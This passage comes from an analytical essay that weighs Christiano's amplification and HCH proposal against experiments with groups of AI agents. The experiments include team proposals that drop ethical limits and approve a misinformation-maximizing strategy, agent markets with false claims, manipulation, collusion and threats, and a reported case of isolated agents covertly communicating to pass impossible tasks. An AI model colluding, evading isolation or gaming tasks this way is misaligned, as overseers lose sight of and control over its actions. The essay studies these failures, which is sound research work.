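Christiano's hope for a secure evaluator depends on dividing up judgment, which Ought tested on a small scale in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim, even if it was false, with smaller claims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against each step. The judges never saw the review, and each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. If any step looked too weak, the whole claim counted as false.

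The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the main claim were right 55% of the time, barely better than the 51% they would have scored by calling every claim false. Accuracy rose to 65% with quotations and to 69% with both quotations and smaller claims. With both, the method accepted eleven claims, ten of them true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Ought chose the cut-offs behind these figures after seeing the data, and some other cut-offs lowered accuracy to 55%. The results also don't show whether the extra level of smaller claims helped.

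The judges made the kind of mistakes to expect from people who see only fragments. Under a different cut-off, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges had failed to notice that necessary evidence was missing. One claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations included the phrases "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which suggests teenagers. The full review made it clear that the activists were older, but no short quotation did. A malign branch could mislead the root Hugh with true statements in the same way.

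Ought hoped that larger trees would do better, and expected trees of depth five to handle many more claims. But larger trees also have more steps that judges can get wrong. The deepest trees in the experiment had about four steps. A tree that branched at the same rate down to depth five would have about 150. If judges wrongly rejected just 1% of sound steps, they would accept a true claim of that size only 22% of the time.

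Ought's judges also disagreed widely about the same step. Copies of Hugh would presumably disagree less. But if Hugh tends to overlook missing evidence, asking more copies of him won't reveal what he missed.

### A million moves without an error

AI agents are cheaper than volunteers, so researchers can use far more of them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used them to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone rarely got past five or six disks.

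The system gave every move to new agents, all running on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent received a written strategy, the disks' positions and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. Several agents answered independently for each move, and the system accepted the first answer to lead every other by three votes. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

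Voting matters a great deal here. Suppose each agent is right with probability p, and all the wrong agents give the same wrong answer. If an answer needs a lead of k votes, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If each agent picks the right move with probability p = 0.999, using a single agent per move would give less than a 1 in 10^455 chance of finishing. Requiring the chosen move to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%.

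These agents worked much like transistors, because people wrote the strategy and decided what counted as one step. Meyerson and colleagues designed the experiment this way to separate carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and they leave open how a system could find good ways to divide a task itself. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether short-lived workers could invent Hessian-free optimization. But it supports the more worrying half of Yudkowsky's argument, because it shows that many unreliable workers can carry out a very long program without error, whether or not any of them knows its purpose.

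The same voting would also protect a malign program. Yudkowsky's workers can't object to a bad program because they can't recognise one, but in this system even a worker who recognised one couldn't stop it. The system threw out any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, so it would discard a written refusal and ask another agent. If the worker chose a different move instead, the others would outvote it.

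Voting also depends on the agents making different mistakes. In a trial on 10,000 steps, two runs never failed on the same step. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one step took 18 rounds to decide. Throwing out badly formatted answers reduced these shared errors. That filter would help much less in a tree of Hughs who are all misled by the same well-written argument.

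### Teams that lose a scruple

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle involves no ethical choices, so it can't show whether a group behaves worse than its members. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same twelve tasks to single AI agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. In ten tasks, the agents had to write a consultant's proposal for a problem taken from a US enforcement action. In one of these, they had to advise a regional bank on how to grow and raise its profits, which the lender Countrywide had allegedly done by discriminating among borrowers. The other two tasks were to write a program that recommends news articles and one that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

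With Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, the teams' proposals were better for the business than those of single agents but less ethical. Most of the ethical scores came from an AI grader that applied the principles Anthropic trains its models to follow. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from also found the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals. Single agents refused more often, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the gap in the AI grader's scores.

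The transcripts suggest how this happened. A single agent saw the whole problem and always considered the ethics. In a team, an agent whose only job was to make financial projections usually made them without considering the ethics. As with the assistant and the pigeon, a worker can't respect a limit that nobody mentioned when assigning the work. Agents with broader roles raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one of the software runs, an agent asked for approval of a strategy that maximized misinformation. The reviewing agent approved it despite having written a more balanced algorithm itself.

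The team got its aim, profit, from the client and lost only the limits on it. This doesn't require a hidden aim, and it falls short of a malign optimizer. But the way the objections were lost looks like the selection among ideas that Christiano worried about. Agents passed on messages that helped with the next piece of work but not those that got in the way, though no agent had set out to suppress them. This explanation comes from reading transcripts, so it is less certain than the gap itself.

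Shen and colleagues also found that simple reviews didn't close the gap, which gives some reason to worry about Christiano's filter. But his examiners would be looking for a problem, while the reviewers in the software teams mostly ran existing tests and approved their colleagues' work.

The choice of model made a large difference. With the later Claude Opus 4.5, the ethical penalty for working in a team fell from 0.483 to 0.045 on the consulting tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 on the sepsis task. On the news task it stayed at 0.142, because the newer model recommended less misinformation both alone and in a team. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap between working alone and working in a team, though one scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and the other had trouble sending emails in the right format. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

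The consulting team's organisational structure had little effect across 90 arrangements. This is somewhat encouraging for HCH, because it suggests that a better Hugh could make a better tree. But the news task shows that a group can be worse than its members even after every member has improved.

### Preferences that appear only in a group

Those teams were pursuing a client's goals, but other experiments have found groups with a bias that nobody gave them. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) builds on experiments in which language models had to agree on a shared convention, such as which symbol to use. Groups came to favor particular conventions even when the individual models had shown no bias.

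A made-up example shows how a group of models can develop a preference that its members lack individually. Suppose a model with no memory of earlier meetings picks A or B equally often. When two models meet and disagree, the one that said B switches 60% of the time, and the one that said A switches 50%. A new model tested alone will show no preference, but a group that keeps meeting will drift toward A.

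Critics suggested that the models might only be reproducing what they had read about such experiments. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that a model following a fixed script would ignore a committed minority pushing for another symbol, so the experiments with such minorities would have failed. It attributes the bias to interaction and accumulated memory. The bias appears in Meta's Llama-3.1 but not in all other models.

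The group developed a preference that no member had beforehand, but only for a symbol. It doesn't search for ways to spread A, so, like the bottle cap, it isn't an optimizer. The effect also depends on agents remembering their earlier meetings. The Hughs in a plain tree have no such memory, though the shared memory in strong HCH could have the same effect.

Groups can also shift on more important questions. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), three models discussed moral dilemmas over several rounds and then reflected on them privately. The groups leaned further than single models toward utilitarian answers, which favour the greatest total benefit even at some individual's expense. If consulting copies of himself moved Hugh's judgment a little in the same direction at every level, the root's answer could be far from any he would give alone. A single discussion among three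 models can't show whether such shifts accumulate.

AI agents misbehave more openly when they compete. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) simulated a market in which AI agents traded by email for different owners. A classifier found false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats in 12.6% of the emails, including some in each of the 20 runs, though nobody had tried to provoke them. Misconduct was correlated with scarcity and with the other side's behavior, and more capable models did not misbehave more. This fits Christiano's view that misalignment comes from particular pressures in a system. Copies of Hugh have no rival owners, so this pressure should be much weaker in a tree.

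### Trained agents and imitated humans

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The group divided up difficult work without a human plan, though one agent coordinated the others and assigned many of the tasks. The incident is weaker evidence that a group can pursue an aim that none of its members has, because many of the agents started with the same objective, to get a passing score on tasks that turned out to be impossible.

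A commenter on *Solving math problems by relay* had described what a tree would need to avoid this. If everyone in a bureaucracy just does their job, nobody will set up a shadow bureaucracy unless asked to, so an overseer can see what is happening by following the official messages. The commenter added that training doesn't produce such workers by default. A model may learn what its trainers reward and aim for that instead of just doing the job.

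Hugh is supposed to be different because nobody trained him to score well on tasks. Yudkowsky accepts this argument for exact imitations. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he writes that a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original, which isn't true of a system trained to win people's approval. But he doubts that anyone could make such a copy safely. It would be harder to build a Go program whose moves a scholar couldn't tell from the Japanese master Shusaku's than to build one that could beat him. And an imitation that only has to convince human judges may differ from the person in any way the judges can't detect.

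Christiano agrees that nobody can count on perfect imitation. He wants imitations that may make many mistakes but definitely do no harmful optimization, and he considers ensuring this a hard problem. Any tree that people could build would therefore consist of trained models, so the experiments with AI agents can't be dismissed just because Hugh is human. But those experiments used general-purpose models, and the case Christiano cares about most is models trained to imitate a single careful person. Shen's comparison could be repeated with such imitations by giving the same questions to one of them alone and to a tree of them.
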